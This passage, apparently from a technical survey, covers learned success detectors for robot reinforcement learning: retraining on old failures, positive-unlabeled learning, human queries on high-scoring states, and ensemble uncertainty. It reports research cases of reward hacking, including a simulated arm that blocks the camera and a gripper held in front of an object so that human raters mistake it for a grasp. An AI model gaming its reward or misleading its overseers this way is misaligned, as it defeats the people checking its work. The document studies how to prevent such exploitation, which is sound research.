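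Old mistakes can return if the software drops old states. Suppose the policy stops leaning the mug and starts holding it above the coaster. If each refit uses only the newest states, the detector soon trains on many hovering mugs and no leaning ones. It may still reject leaning mugs for a while, but it is no longer trained to. By the time the score for hovering falls, leaning may again be the highest-scoring failure. Zhu and Wang's buffer delays this by four rounds. For a short run, there's little reason to drop anything, since all 6,200 images from the mug experiment would take up only about 130 MB uncompressed.

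The final detector may also work badly for a different policy, because that policy might make mistakes that weren't in the detector's training data. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this kind of reuse for a method that adds a learned correction to a flawed reward. New policies trained from scratch on the corrected rewards generally did well. But in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the original run. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the one used to repair the reward.

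### Retraining on checked outcomes

Most recent robot systems that retrain a large reward model label each attempt as a success or failure and train on that label, rather than labeling every visited state as a failure.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) periodically update a vision-language model this way in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*. The model uses recent camera frames to predict whether the attempt will succeed. For the last frame, the training target is the actual outcome. For earlier frames, the target is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model that also receives the next frame, so information about the outcome gradually spreads back to earlier frames.

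With these updates, success on physical robots rose by 20% to 26% over the starting policies. In unfamiliar conditions, it rose by 35% to 36%, and was 15% to 20% higher than with a fixed version of the same model. This is good evidence that updating the model helps, but it doesn't show that the updates removed false positives, because a forecast of success depends on the policy as well as the scene. If a half-inserted memory module used to lead to success 10% of the time and now does so 60% of the time, the old forecast is wrong even though the model never classified a failure as a success.

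*π∗₀.₆* (2025) also collects new attempts with outcome labels and trains a value function on all the data collected so far. The value function detects failures and estimates how long the task will take. Keeping all the data makes it less likely to stop detecting earlier mistakes.

Other systems learn a simulator from video and train the policy inside it. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), one model predicts both the next camera frames and whether the attempt succeeds. Each improved policy then makes new attempts, and the researchers refit the model on them. After two rounds, real-world success had risen by 36.7% on one task and 26.6% on another. The refits improved both the simulated video and the reward, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from a better success detector.

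*VLAW* keeps adding new robot attempts to the data for its video model, but fine-tunes its success detector, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, only in the first round. This keeps the process simple, but the detector never trains on the failures that later policies produce.

Refitting a large model such as Robometer takes far more computation than refitting a small classifier. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues reduced the computation with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. But they adapted Robometer only once, before the policy started training, and too many attempts made it worse. Repeated refits could also make it worse unless someone tests the model after each one. A small classifier on top of a fixed image network takes little computation to refit, but Johannsmeier and Narang keep theirs frozen and rely on staged hard negatives instead.

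A sensible compromise is to start with staged failures, then add the policy's own failures as they appear and never delete them. It also helps to set aside some recordings of every mistake found so far, along with varied real successes, and score them after each refit. If an old mistake now scores higher than the successes, the detector needs more examples of it before training continues. If the successes' scores have dropped, the failure examples probably include too many real successes.

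## When real successes are labelled as failures

VICE labels every state the policy visits as a failure, so more of these labels are wrong as the policy improves. If the mug is on the coaster in 30% of the visited states, 30% of the failure labels are wrong. Images of the mug on the coaster then appear under both labels, and the detector can reduce its loss further only by using some other difference between the two sets of images. Suppose someone took the success photographs in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon. A detector that relies on morning light can separate the two sets almost perfectly, but it gives low scores to everything the robot does, including its successes.

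### How much harm the wrong labels do

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found this problem in simulated robot arms that learned from 100 human demonstrations per task. Their baseline detector learned to tell images of the demonstrations from images of the policy's attempts. With this detector as the reward, an arm learned to lift a block, but it failed when two extra blocks were on the table, even though the demonstrations also included those extra blocks. The researchers concluded that the detector relied on irrelevant details such as the positions of the extra blocks.

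Training was changed in two ways. First, the detector was penalised for distinguishing the opening frames of a demonstration from those of an attempt, since neither shows any progress yet. Second, an attempt ended once its score had stayed above the episode's median for ten steps, so that fewer successful states became failure examples. The robot arms matched the demonstrators on four tasks with both changes, but failed completely at inserting a block with early endings alone. Early endings could also make exploitation harder to correct, because false positives also score highly and so fewer of them would become failure examples.

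*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) measured the harm from wrong labels directly. The agent followed written instructions in a simulated grid world, and the detector judged whole episodes. In one version, the software used the simulator's true reward to remove successful episodes from the failure examples, but the policy never received that reward. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

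| Task | Demonstrations | All the policy's episodes labelled failure | Successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | about 2,000 | 52.3% | 99.5% |
| Go to an object | 125,000 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Pick up an object | about 5,500 | 60.4% | 98.2% |
| Pick up an object | 354,000 | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| Put one object next to another | about 3,900 | 26.9% | 66.7% |
| Put one object next to another | 250,000 | 94.9% | 97.4% |

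The wrong labels did far more harm when there were few demonstrations, probably because a network can memorise a small set more easily. Robot projects often have only dozens of success examples.

Removing the successes requires knowing which episodes succeeded, so this version is useful only for diagnosis. For practical use, Żołna and colleagues paired each of the policy's episodes with a different instruction. An episode in which the agent went to the yellow key is almost certainly a failure at "go to the green ball". They combined this with a second detector that learned to reject unfinished demonstrations. With the small demonstration sets, success rates were between 96.5% and 98.9% on all three tasks. The method works only on tasks with several possible instructions.

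### Treating visited states as a mixture

Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier from known positive examples and an unlabeled set that contains both positives and negatives. Here the known positives are the success examples, and the unlabeled set is the states the policy visits.

Let η be the success share, the fraction of visited states that are real successes. Let L₀ be the average loss on a set of states if all of them have the label "failure", and L₁ the average loss if all have the label "success". The loss on the visited states has two parts:

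L₀(visited) = η L₀(visited successes) + (1 − η) L₀(visited failures).

Nobody knows which visited states are successes. But if they look like the known successes, the loss on the known successes can stand in for theirs. Rearranging gives

(1 − η) L₀(visited failures) = L₀(visited) − η L₀(known successes).

The right-hand side needs no failure labels. Adding η L₁(known successes) gives the full training loss.

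Suppose 30% of visited states are successes that the detector scores 0.9, and the rest are failures that it scores 0.1. If every state is labelled a failure, each success has a loss of −ln(0.1) = 2.303 and each real failure has a loss of −ln(0.9) = 0.105. The average loss is 0.3 × 2.303 + 0.7 × 0.105 = 0.765, and about 90% of it comes from successes that the detector judged correctly. If the known successes also score 0.9, subtracting 0.3 × 2.303 leaves 0.074, which is the real failures' contribution.

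| Assumed success share | Estimated loss from failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.765 |
| 0.1 | 0.534 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.074 |
| 0.5 | −0.387 |

With an assumed share of 0.1, most of the remaining 0.534 still comes from real successes, so training keeps pushing their scores down. The full loss is lowest when real successes score 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. VICE's formula would give them 1/1.3, or 0.77, if the examples look like the policy's successes. Badly underestimating the share can be worse than making no correction, because the known successes also have a weight of only 0.1 in the loss.

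The estimate also depends on the examples covering the ways the policy succeeds. If every photograph shows the mug with its handle to the right, the detector may still learn to reject mugs with the handle to the left, even with the subtraction.

### The non-negative correction

A real loss can't be negative, but the estimate can be, even when the share of successes is correct. Suppose a network memorises the success photographs and scores them 0.999, but scores every visited state 0.01. The estimated loss from failures is 0.01 − 0.3 × 6.91 = −2.06. By this measure the detector is excellent, although it rejects every success the policy achieves.

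Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, solved this by replacing the estimate with

max(0, L₀(visited) − η L₀(known successes)).

In practice, the algorithm estimates the loss on small batches of data, where chance alone can produce slightly negative values. It can therefore allow values down to −β. If a batch's estimate falls below −β, the algorithm takes a step that raises the estimate, which partly undoes the memorisation.

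In a test of the correction, networks learned to separate even from odd handwritten digits using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The network trained without the correction at first had a lower test loss than an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits, but finished with a higher one. The network trained with the correction finished with the lowest test loss of the three.

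### Xu and Denil's experiments

Xu and Denil brought this method to reward learning in 2019. Their detector minimises

η L₁(demonstrations) + max(−β, L₀(visited) − η L₀(demonstrations)),

where the visited states come from the replay buffer. The preprint also writes this loss out with logarithms, but that version swaps the two datasets. The version published in 2020 corrects the mistake.

The experiments tested the method in simulation on a two-legged walker and on an arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack a red cube on a blue one. A policy trained on the true reward supplied 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. The detector received only 64×64-pixel images, while the policy received exact positions, which made the policy's task easier. The experiments compared four detectors, with five runs each: an ordinary one, one with heavy image augmentation, and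 positive-unlabeled detectors with and without the non-negative correction.

Policies trained with any of the four detectors walked nearly as well as the expert. On lifting, training with the corrected detector produced a nearly expert policy much faster than training with the augmented detector. On stacking, the policy trained with the corrected detector did much better than the one trained with the augmented detector, but not as well as the expert.

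On the held-out lifting recordings, the augmented detector rejected more and more real demonstrations, while the corrected detector continued to accept all of them and almost none of the failures. By the end, the corrected detector also accepted about half of the visited states, matching the assumed share of 0.5. This isn't independent evidence that half of those states were successes, because the loss pushes the detector towards accepting that share.

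In the 2020 version, Xu and Denil are more cautious about long runs. They report that the correction doesn't entirely prevent overfitting, and that performance on lifting and stacking eventually levels off and declines. They suspect the constantly changing data is the cause.

### Switching off unreliable rewards

Xu and Denil also used positive-unlabeled learning to guard against exploitation of a separate reward model. They first trained this model on images with known rewards. A second network, the reliability classifier, then learned which states resembled those images. Its positive examples were the images with known rewards, where the reward model's error was low, and its unlabeled examples were the policy's visited states. The policy's reward was

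r(s) if D(s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise,

where r is the reward model and D is the reliability classifier. Labelling all visited states "unreliable" would repeat the original problem, because the classifier would learn to reject familiar states as well.

The known rewards came from the simulator and covered 50 episodes each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. The episodes spanned every stage of an expert policy's training, from random movements to skilled behaviour. Without the reliability classifier, the policies still exploited the reward model. The walker held a walking pose without moving. When lifting, the arm dropped the banana while the gripper was outside the camera's view, and when stacking, it blocked the camera's view of all the objects. With the classifier, the lifting reward dropped to zero as soon as the gripper left the camera's view.

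On lifting, only the version with the non-negative correction performed about as well as the true reward. With a reliability classifier that treated all visited states as unreliable, performance on lifting and stacking improved early and then declined. Xu and Denil measured the reward errors on lifting. The reward model alone gave too much reward, the version with ordinary labels gave too little, and the corrected version had the smallest error.

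The reliability classifier can't catch the reward model's mistakes in familiar states. If the training images include examples of each drawer open and the reward model confuses the two, the wrong drawer looks familiar when open, and the policy still gets the reward for opening it. The classifier can also withhold reward from a real success that looks new.

### Setting the success share

The right share of successes to assume changes as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed within each run and chose it by trial, using values from 0.25 to 0.7. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. Much lower values made the detector reject almost everything, and much higher ones made it accept almost everything. They suggest changing the share on a schedule or estimating it during training, but tested neither.

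The share of successes is a fraction of the states in the replay buffer, so it can be much lower than the current success rate. If half of the episodes succeed, and in those the mug is on the coaster for the last 20 of 100 steps, 10% of the states are successes. If that figure rose steadily from zero during training and the buffer kept everything, the share in the buffer would be about 5%. Checking a random sample of states gives a direct estimate. For example, 30 successes among 100 states would put the share between roughly 21% and 40%.

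Overestimating the share can bring exploitation back. Suppose the policy never puts the mug on the coaster but leans it against the edge in 40% of visited states, and the assumed share is 0.4. If all other states score near zero, the estimated loss from failures is about

0.4 × (loss on leaning mugs − loss on success photographs).

As long as leaning mugs score no higher than the photographs, the non-negative correction removes the penalty for accepting them, because the quantity it corrects is zero or negative. Ordinary failure labels on these states would push the leaning mug's score down. Until the policy starts to succeed, these labels are correct and the mixture assumption only weakens them.

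*Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) makes the related criticism that minimising these estimates penalises negatives too little. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) addresses cases that are still difficult, where one class is rare and some positives are hard to distinguish from negatives, as successes often are from near-misses. Known failures would help, and Xu and Denil derived a loss that includes them but didn't test it.

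### Later tests on robot tasks

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, tested positive-unlabeled learning on four tasks with a simulated arm and found that it helped on three. The policy learned from 8,000 stored episodes per task without further practice, so the share of successes in the data never changed. On a sliding task, the policy kept the task solved for an average of 214 of 400 steps, compared with 173 without positive-unlabeled learning and 312 with the true reward. On stacking a banana, it averaged 257 steps, compared with 232 without positive-unlabeled learning and 300 with the true reward.

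They set the share to 0.5, although only about a quarter of the episodes succeeded. Their positive examples included every state in a demonstration, so the right share wasn't simply the success rate. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) also reports that its results weren't sensitive to the assumed share. Its method uses one classifier to pick out visited states that are safe to label as failures, then trains the final detector on those. Neither result shows that the share is unimportant when the policy keeps changing.

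*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) reports much worse results with Xu and Denil's method. It was tested on seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 examples of finished states for each, and made no progress on picking an object from a bin or hammering a nail. VICE also failed on both, while the paper's own method, which predicts future success directly, solved them. Xu and Denil had used full demonstrations, which also show the states on the way to success. With only finished states, the reward may have varied too little between states for the policy to learn from it.

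These tests were all in simulation. *REBOOT* (2023) used a VICE detector on a physical robot and reports that such methods are often unstable. It kept the failure labels and relied on mixup and a gradient penalty. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) also kept the labels and used mixup, spectral normalization and image augmentation. Frozen detectors like those of Johannsmeier and Narang avoid the problem because the policy's successes never become failure examples.

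## Asking a person to label the states the detector rates highest

It is hard to estimate how many visited states are successes, but a person can see at once whether an image shows the mug on the coaster. A training run produces thousands of images, too many to label, so Singh and colleagues ask a person to label only a few dozen of the images the detector scores highest. They call this reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ).

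### The query rule

The policy starts practising with a detector trained on some labelled images. At fixed intervals, the software selects state sₖ, where

k = argmax g(sₜ), over all steps t since the last query,

and g(sₜ) is the detector's score. This is simply the highest-scoring image since the last question. A person answers yes or no, the software adds the image and the answer to the training examples, and the detector trains a little longer before practice resumes. The interval depends on the planned length of training and on how many questions the person is willing to answer. In the mug experiment it was 250 steps, so the person labelled 0.4% of the images.

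A common alternative is to ask about the image whose score is nearest 0.5, where the detector is least certain. Singh and colleagues found that this didn't work very well, though they give no figures. They explain that the detector doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, as long as it has no false positives for the policy to exploit, and those are among the high-scoring states. If a leaning mug scores 0.97 and a mug halfway across the table scores 0.5, training favours the leaning mug, so labelling that one is more useful. Early in training, when almost everything scores 0.01, the policy can learn to exploit even a false positive that scores 0.5, but that is then the highest-scoring state, so the person is asked to label it.

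Suppose the policy has visited 10,000 states, and the 25 with the highest scores are 20 false positives and 5 real successes. A random state has a 0.2% chance of being a false positive, and a person who labels 25 random states has only a 5% chance of finding one. A random state from the top 25 has an 80% chance of being a false positive. Otherwise it is a real success, which is also useful to label because it may look different from the original examples. If all 20 false positives score above 0.9, labeling the state with the score nearest 0.5 finds none of them.

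### Results in simulation and on a real robot

Singh and colleagues tested RAQ alone and VICE-RAQ, which combines RAQ with VICE, a method that labels every visited state as a failure. The simulated tasks were pushing a mug onto a coaster, opening a cabinet door by 45 degrees and lifting a tennis ball to a point 20 cm above the table. Each method started with 10 success images per task and was run five times. The software requested a label every 25,000 steps for the mug, every 10,000 for the door and every 1,000 for the ball.

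VICE-RAQ and VICE alone both solved the mug task in every run, while RAQ solved it only in some. On the door task, VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100% success in all runs, but VICE and RAQ each failed in some. VICE-RAQ did much better than the other methods on the ball task, where VICE was slightly ahead of RAQ. The plain classifier failed in most runs on the door and ball tasks, and so did a true reward given only for success. That reward has no false positives, so VICE-RAQ must have some other advantage besides avoiding them, as in the original VICE experiments.

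On the physical arm, each task started with 80 success images. The table gives success rates over 10 trials per trained policy. Only RAQ and VICE-RAQ used the queries.

| Task | Robot time | Queries | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
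| Put a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The queries clearly helped on the mug task, where VICE failed every trial without them, but they weren't needed on the cloth task. RAQ failed on the book task despite having the most labels, perhaps because 75 answers covered too few of the possible failures.

Ten trials can't distinguish a perfect policy from a fairly good one, since a policy that succeeds 70% of the time has about a 3% chance of succeeding in all ten. If two policies were equally good, a gap as large as 60% versus 100% would occur by chance about 9% of the time. A gap between 0% and 100% is much too large to attribute to chance. The results could still vary between training runs, as they did for RAQ and VICE in simulation, and Singh and colleagues appear to have trained each real policy only once. They also don't report how often the detectors were wrong,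 so the table shows that the policies improved but not whether the detectors produced fewer false positives.

Answering the questions takes little time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a person comparing about 900 pairs of video clips in under an hour, or roughly four seconds each. At that rate, 75 answers would take five minutes. However, the person has to be available throughout the three hours of training, and Singh and colleagues list the number of queries as a limitation of their method.

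### With VICE, a "no" adds nothing

RAQ uses the image as a training example whether the person answers "yes" or "no". VICE-RAQ keeps the image as a success example only if the answer is "yes". A "no" adds nothing new, because VICE already treats that state as a failure.

Asking a person for labels reduces VICE's tendency to reject real successes. Suppose the robot puts the mug on the coaster with the handle to the left in 100 of 6,200 visited states, but all 80 success photographs show the handle to the right. The best score for the left-handled mug is 0. Once the person confirms one image of it as a success, the left-handled mug makes up 1/81 of the success examples and 100/6,200 of the visited states, so VICE's formula gives a best score of 0.43. After five confirmations, the best score is 0.78. The confirmed images also stay among the failure examples, but each is only one of thousands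 there.

On the real mug task, 25 questions could add at most 25 success examples to the original 80. Singh and colleagues don't report how VICE performs if it starts with 25 more photographs instead. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from choosing images by their score and how much from having more success examples.

A project could also give the images labeled "no" extra weight among the failures. The detector would then learn to reject a rare false positive before the policy had visited it hundreds of times. Singh and colleagues did not test this.

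### Correcting the detector while the robot practises

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) use an "ever-correcting reward classifier" in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, because a classifier with 95% precision after offline training can still produce many false positives and false negatives once the robot starts practising. The usual remedy is to collect more data with a random policy and write extra rules by hand, but they consider this too laborious.

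This problem can arise just because successes become rarer. *HACTS* (2025), which describes the remote-control system that Zhao and colleagues build on, used a classifier trained on 200 success and about 1,000 failure examples. If a classifier recognises 95% of the successes in such a dataset with 95% precision, it wrongly accepts 10 of the 1,000 failures, or 1%. During practice, perhaps one image in 100 shows a success. With the same error rates, precision would fall to 49%.

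In Zhao and colleagues' system, a person watches the robot and can take over its movements. When the classifier gives a false positive or a false negative, the person corrects the label with a foot pedal, and the software adds the correction to the classifier's data and retrains the classifier. An episode ends as soon as the classifier detects success, so the person can see a false positive when it happens. The person can therefore check each high-scoring state that the classifier detects as a success, and the system needs no rule for selecting them. A false negative is also visible, because the episode continues after the robot has finished the task.

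Zhao and colleagues trained robots on eight tasks, for 40 to 65 minutes each. Their learning algorithm, SiLRI, imitates the person's corrections to the robot's movements more closely in situations where those corrections are consistent. They compared it with other methods, including HIL-SERL, on four tasks, with 15 trials each. SiLRI's success rate at closing a bin was 100%, compared with 93% for HIL-SERL. The rates were 67% and 27% at pushing a T-shaped block, 100% and 0% at hanging a decorative knot, and 87% and 47% at picking up a spoon.

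These results don't show how much the label corrections helped, because Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy without them. They call the corrections critical for all the reinforcement learning methods in their experiments, so HIL-SERL probably used them too.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *EvoHIL*. Their operator signals when the robot has succeeded, and each confirmed image becomes a success example. Every other image becomes a provisional failure example, even if the detector has just rewarded it, so the detector's own positive predictions never serve as training labels. The software accepts a retrained detector only if its balanced accuracy on held-out labels exceeds 0.92, and then moves the working detector's weights only a tenth of the way towards the new ones.

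The robot had to push a piece of candy or stow a medicine box, and the scene changed twice during training. By the end, the updated detector agreed with the operator's labels 96% of the time on the candy task and 91% on the box task, compared with about 46% and 40% for the original detector. This measure does not estimate true accuracy, because it uses images from the detector's own training data and counts every unconfirmed success as a failure. The robot's success rate is better evidence. Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93% of trials with the candy and 73% with the box, while a version without detector updates succeeded in 70% and 47%. Each of these success rates comes from one selected policy, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

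Relying on confirmations can also reintroduce mislabelled successes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the detector recognises a success before the operator signals, the episode ends and the image may enter the data as a failure. This could happen more often as the detector gets faster at recognising success, unless the operator also confirms its correct detections.

Leaving a poor detector uncorrected can take more human time than labelling. When *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* used RoboReward on a real arm, the model distinguished poorly between near-successes and successes. The operator had to keep taking control of the robot, and the success rate did not improve reliably.

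### High scores are not the only ones worth checking

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* gives some evidence against asking only about high scores. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) generate imaginary behaviour from a learned model of the environment, so that a person can label a false positive before the policy reaches it. They choose which behaviour to ask about in four ways: by the highest predicted reward, the lowest predicted reward, the greatest disagreement among several reward models, and the greatest difference from earlier examples. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels in place of a person.

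In one experiment, an agent had to move through a square to a goal while avoiding a trap. The starting examples led from the lower left towards the goal, and the reward model wrongly predicted high reward beyond the goal, in the upper right corner. The first high-reward queries were for states in that corner, and the labels corrected the mistake. But leaving out the high-reward queries did not make the final reward model less accurate, while leaving out the disagreement queries did.

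That result contradicts Singh and colleagues less than it seems to. Reddy and colleagues measured accuracy over states spread evenly across the square, so a mistake counted equally whether or not a policy would exploit it. Singh and colleagues chose their rule because they did not need that kind of accuracy. In a car-racing game, however, Reddy and colleagues measured the agent's true reward, and leaving out the low-reward queries lowered it the most. Those queries showed the car leaving the road, which was otherwise rare in the data.

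Labelling imaginary states helped most when the agent later started somewhere new. In the square, agents whose reward models were trained only on visited states never succeeded from the opposite corner, because they had not learned about the trap. When the starting point stayed the same, labelling visited states worked as well or better, so Singh and colleagues' simpler approach may be enough for a robot that will keep working at the same table.

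*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) compares the effects of false successes and false failures on language agents trained in environments that a model simulates. With no corrections to the reward, the agents reached 45.0%. Correcting only false successes raised this to 60.5%, and correcting only false failures raised it to 52.5%. False successes were 2.9 to 10.9 times as common as false failures. But correcting both kinds gave only 55.0%, less than correcting false successes alone, which suggests that differences of a few points may be noise. False failures were more common in recordings from another environment, ALFWorld, which contained 97 of them and 45 false successes.

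Labeling only the states the detector rates highest won't reveal successes that it scores near zero. One way to look for these is to label states that come just before an event that can happen only after success. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) does this in a simple version of Minecraft. An agent can collect a broken ladder only inside a storage area, so the state just before it gets the ladder probably shows the storage area. A person labels these states instead of random ones, which would rarely show it. On a robot, a person could similarly label the last image of an episode in which the gripper released the object.

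### Repeated questions and wrong answers

If the robot leans the mug against the coaster for 40 steps, the 40 highest-scoring images may be almost identical, and asking a person to label all of them would waste 39 questions. Singh and colleagues' rule selects one image per interval, but it can select the same pose again in the next interval if one label has not lowered that pose's score enough. When a person labels several images at once, taking at most one from each episode helps avoid near-duplicates.

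Choosing images that differ from earlier ones is not always reliable. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the queries meant to be novel kept producing digits that looked alike to a person. These queries helped at first but later made learning less efficient.

The rule also finds fewer false positives as the policy improves. If the 20 false positives in the earlier example are mixed with 2,000 high-scoring successes instead of 5, the person will see one in only about 1% of questions. The remaining failures may also be harder for the detector to recognize. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) trained a policy only on truly successful attempts at a task with a tray. Fewer attempts ended with the detector accepting a hovering object, but the detector accepted a larger share of the attempts that ended with the object hovering. Late in training, it makes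 sense to ask more questions or to choose images that a second camera or sensor marks as suspicious.

The share of failures among the new success examples can be much higher than the person's error rate. Suppose 80% of the queried images are false positives and the person mislabels 5% of the failures and 5% of the successes. Then 4% of queries produce a wrong "yes" and 19% a correct one, so about one in six of the new success examples is really a failure. VICE-RAQ limits the damage because it keeps adding similar failures from the visited states as negative examples. In RAQ, only a later query can correct the mistake. Letting the person answer "can't tell" would keep doubtful images out of the data.

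A short clip may be easier to judge than a single image. In *PEBBLE* (2021), people or simulated teachers compared clips of a robot's behaviour, and the reward model learned more from longer clips than from single steps. *PEBBLE* suggests that the longer clips gave more context.

### Rewards stored before the correction

The software also has to correct the rewards already in the replay buffer. Singh and colleagues recompute each reward when they sample it, whereas *PEBBLE* recomputes the whole buffer after each update of the reward model. Recomputing the buffer significantly improved PEBBLE's performance on a simulated four-legged robot.

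Zhang and colleagues leave old rewards unchanged to give the learning algorithm a stable history. Their buffer holds 200,000 records, and the two training runs with changing scenes lasted 40,000 and 100,000 steps, so a false reward could stay in the data until training ended. They don't compare this choice with recomputing the rewards.

If a false positive also ended the episode, the software has to remove the end-of-episode marker as well as correct the reward. Zhao and colleagues give a reward of 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step, and they multiply later rewards by 0.97 per step. Suppose the software changes a false 10 to −0.05 but leaves the marker in place. Reaching that state then appears to give a total reward of −0.05, compared with about −1.56 for failing for a full 90 steps. The policy could still learn to seek out the false positive because it ends the episode early.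 Removing the marker fixes this, because the algorithm then estimates what would have happened next.

### When the camera misleads the person too

A person can correct the detector only if they can see what it got wrong. *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. People trained it by comparing video clips, and it learned to hold its gripper in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on camera. They preferred these clips, so more comparisons from the same view would have reinforced the mistake. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

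The same thing could happen with Singh and colleagues' queries if the person sees only the robot's camera image. A gripper in front of the mug might hide the gap between the mug and the coaster from both the person and the detector. If the person then answered "yes" by mistake, VICE-RAQ would permanently use the image as a success example.

One advantage of correcting labels beside the robot is that the person can look from another angle. If the person labels recordings instead, a second camera that the detector doesn't use can provide another view. The robot can also test the result before the person labels it, for instance by lifting its gripper to show whether the object comes with it.

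## Using the detector's uncertainty

A person who labels images during training has to be available for as long as the robot practises. Software can do part of this job if it can estimate where the detector is likely to be wrong and change the reward there.

A pessimistic reward lowers the score in states where the detector is unsure, so the policy has less reason to visit those states. An optimistic reward raises the score there, so the policy visits them and the software can retrain the detector on what happened. If the detector has never been trained on a mug wedged under the gripper, a pessimistic reward for that state might be 0.1 and an optimistic one 0.5. Which reward is safe depends mostly on whether anyone will retrain the detector.

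The detector's score doesn't measure this kind of uncertainty. A score of 0.5 may mean that the training set had many similar images and half were successes, or that it had no similar images. A detector can also give 0.99 to something entirely new, like the mug that slid past the coaster. Both kinds of reward therefore need a separate measure of uncertainty.

### Ensembles

The usual way to measure uncertainty is to compare the scores of an ensemble, a group of detectors trained for the same task from different starting weights or on different samples of the data. The detectors give similar scores on images like the training examples because they were fitted to much the same labels, but their scores may differ widely on unfamiliar images, where the labels don't determine them.

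Suppose five detectors score a leaning mug 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.10, for a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.37. The table compares three ways of combining the scores for the mug, for a real success that the detectors score 0.85, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.75, and for a wrong-drawer failure that all five score 0.90.

| Combined score | Leaning mug | Real success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
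| Mean | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

With only the first detector, the leaning mug would get a higher reward than the success. Averaging the five detectors' scores puts the success ahead, and the two pessimistic rules widen the gap. None of these methods helps with the wrong drawer, because all five detectors make the same mistake and their scores agree.

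Requiring every detector to accept an image also means rejecting more successes. If each detector recognises 95% of successes and accepts 10% of failures, and their errors are independent, all five accept only 0.001% of failures but 77% of successes. But if 2% of failures fool all five, adding more detectors that are fooled by the same failures can't bring the false-positive rate below 2%. The threshold also has to be recalibrated on the combined score, and a single detector with a stricter threshold might do just as well.

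Detectors trained on the same examples are likely to make the same mistakes, and resampling the data can't add a kind of failure that nobody recorded. Building an ensemble from five small networks on top of one fixed image network takes little compute, but all five will lack any information that the image network leaves out. If its features don't record which drawer is open, none of the five can learn to detect it.

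### One formula for the different rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that includes several of these rules as special cases. They treat the reward r for an output as uncertain, with a probability distribution p that an ensemble can approximate. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

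r̃ = min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p)} = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward by exp(−r/β), which moves weight towards the lowest scores. With a very large β, moving any weight costs too much, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest-scoring detector, and the formula gives the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly

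μ − σ²/(2β).

This penalises the variance, whereas the rule in the first table subtracts the standard deviation. Changing both minus signs in the logarithmic formula to plus signs gives β log E_p[exp(r/β)], an optimistic reward that is never below the mean.

The formulas give these rewards for the leaning mug. The variance is 0.17 when we divide by four instead of five, as Hahami and colleagues do.

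| β | Pessimistic formula | Mean minus variance penalty | Optimistic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | −1.11 | 0.89 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.10 | No lower limit | 0.95 |

The variance penalty is a good approximation when β is large, but at β = 0.05 it gives a reward far below that of any detector in the ensemble. The scores here fall into two separate groups, so they are far from normally distributed.

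For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary as for the KL penalty on the policy, which leaves one fewer setting to tune, but they say the two values need not be equal. Variance estimates from small ensembles are imprecise. With five members, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance, so the penalty for any one image can be badly wrong.

The paper is theoretical and concerns language models. It makes clear what each rule assumes but includes no experiments showing which one prevents exploitation.

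### Evidence from small simulations

McKinney and colleagues also tested averaging in their simulated world of two rooms, where some policies trained on a single frozen reward model had failed. They trained five reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and used the average of their outputs as the reward. Every policy trained on this reward did at least as well as the original policy it was compared with.

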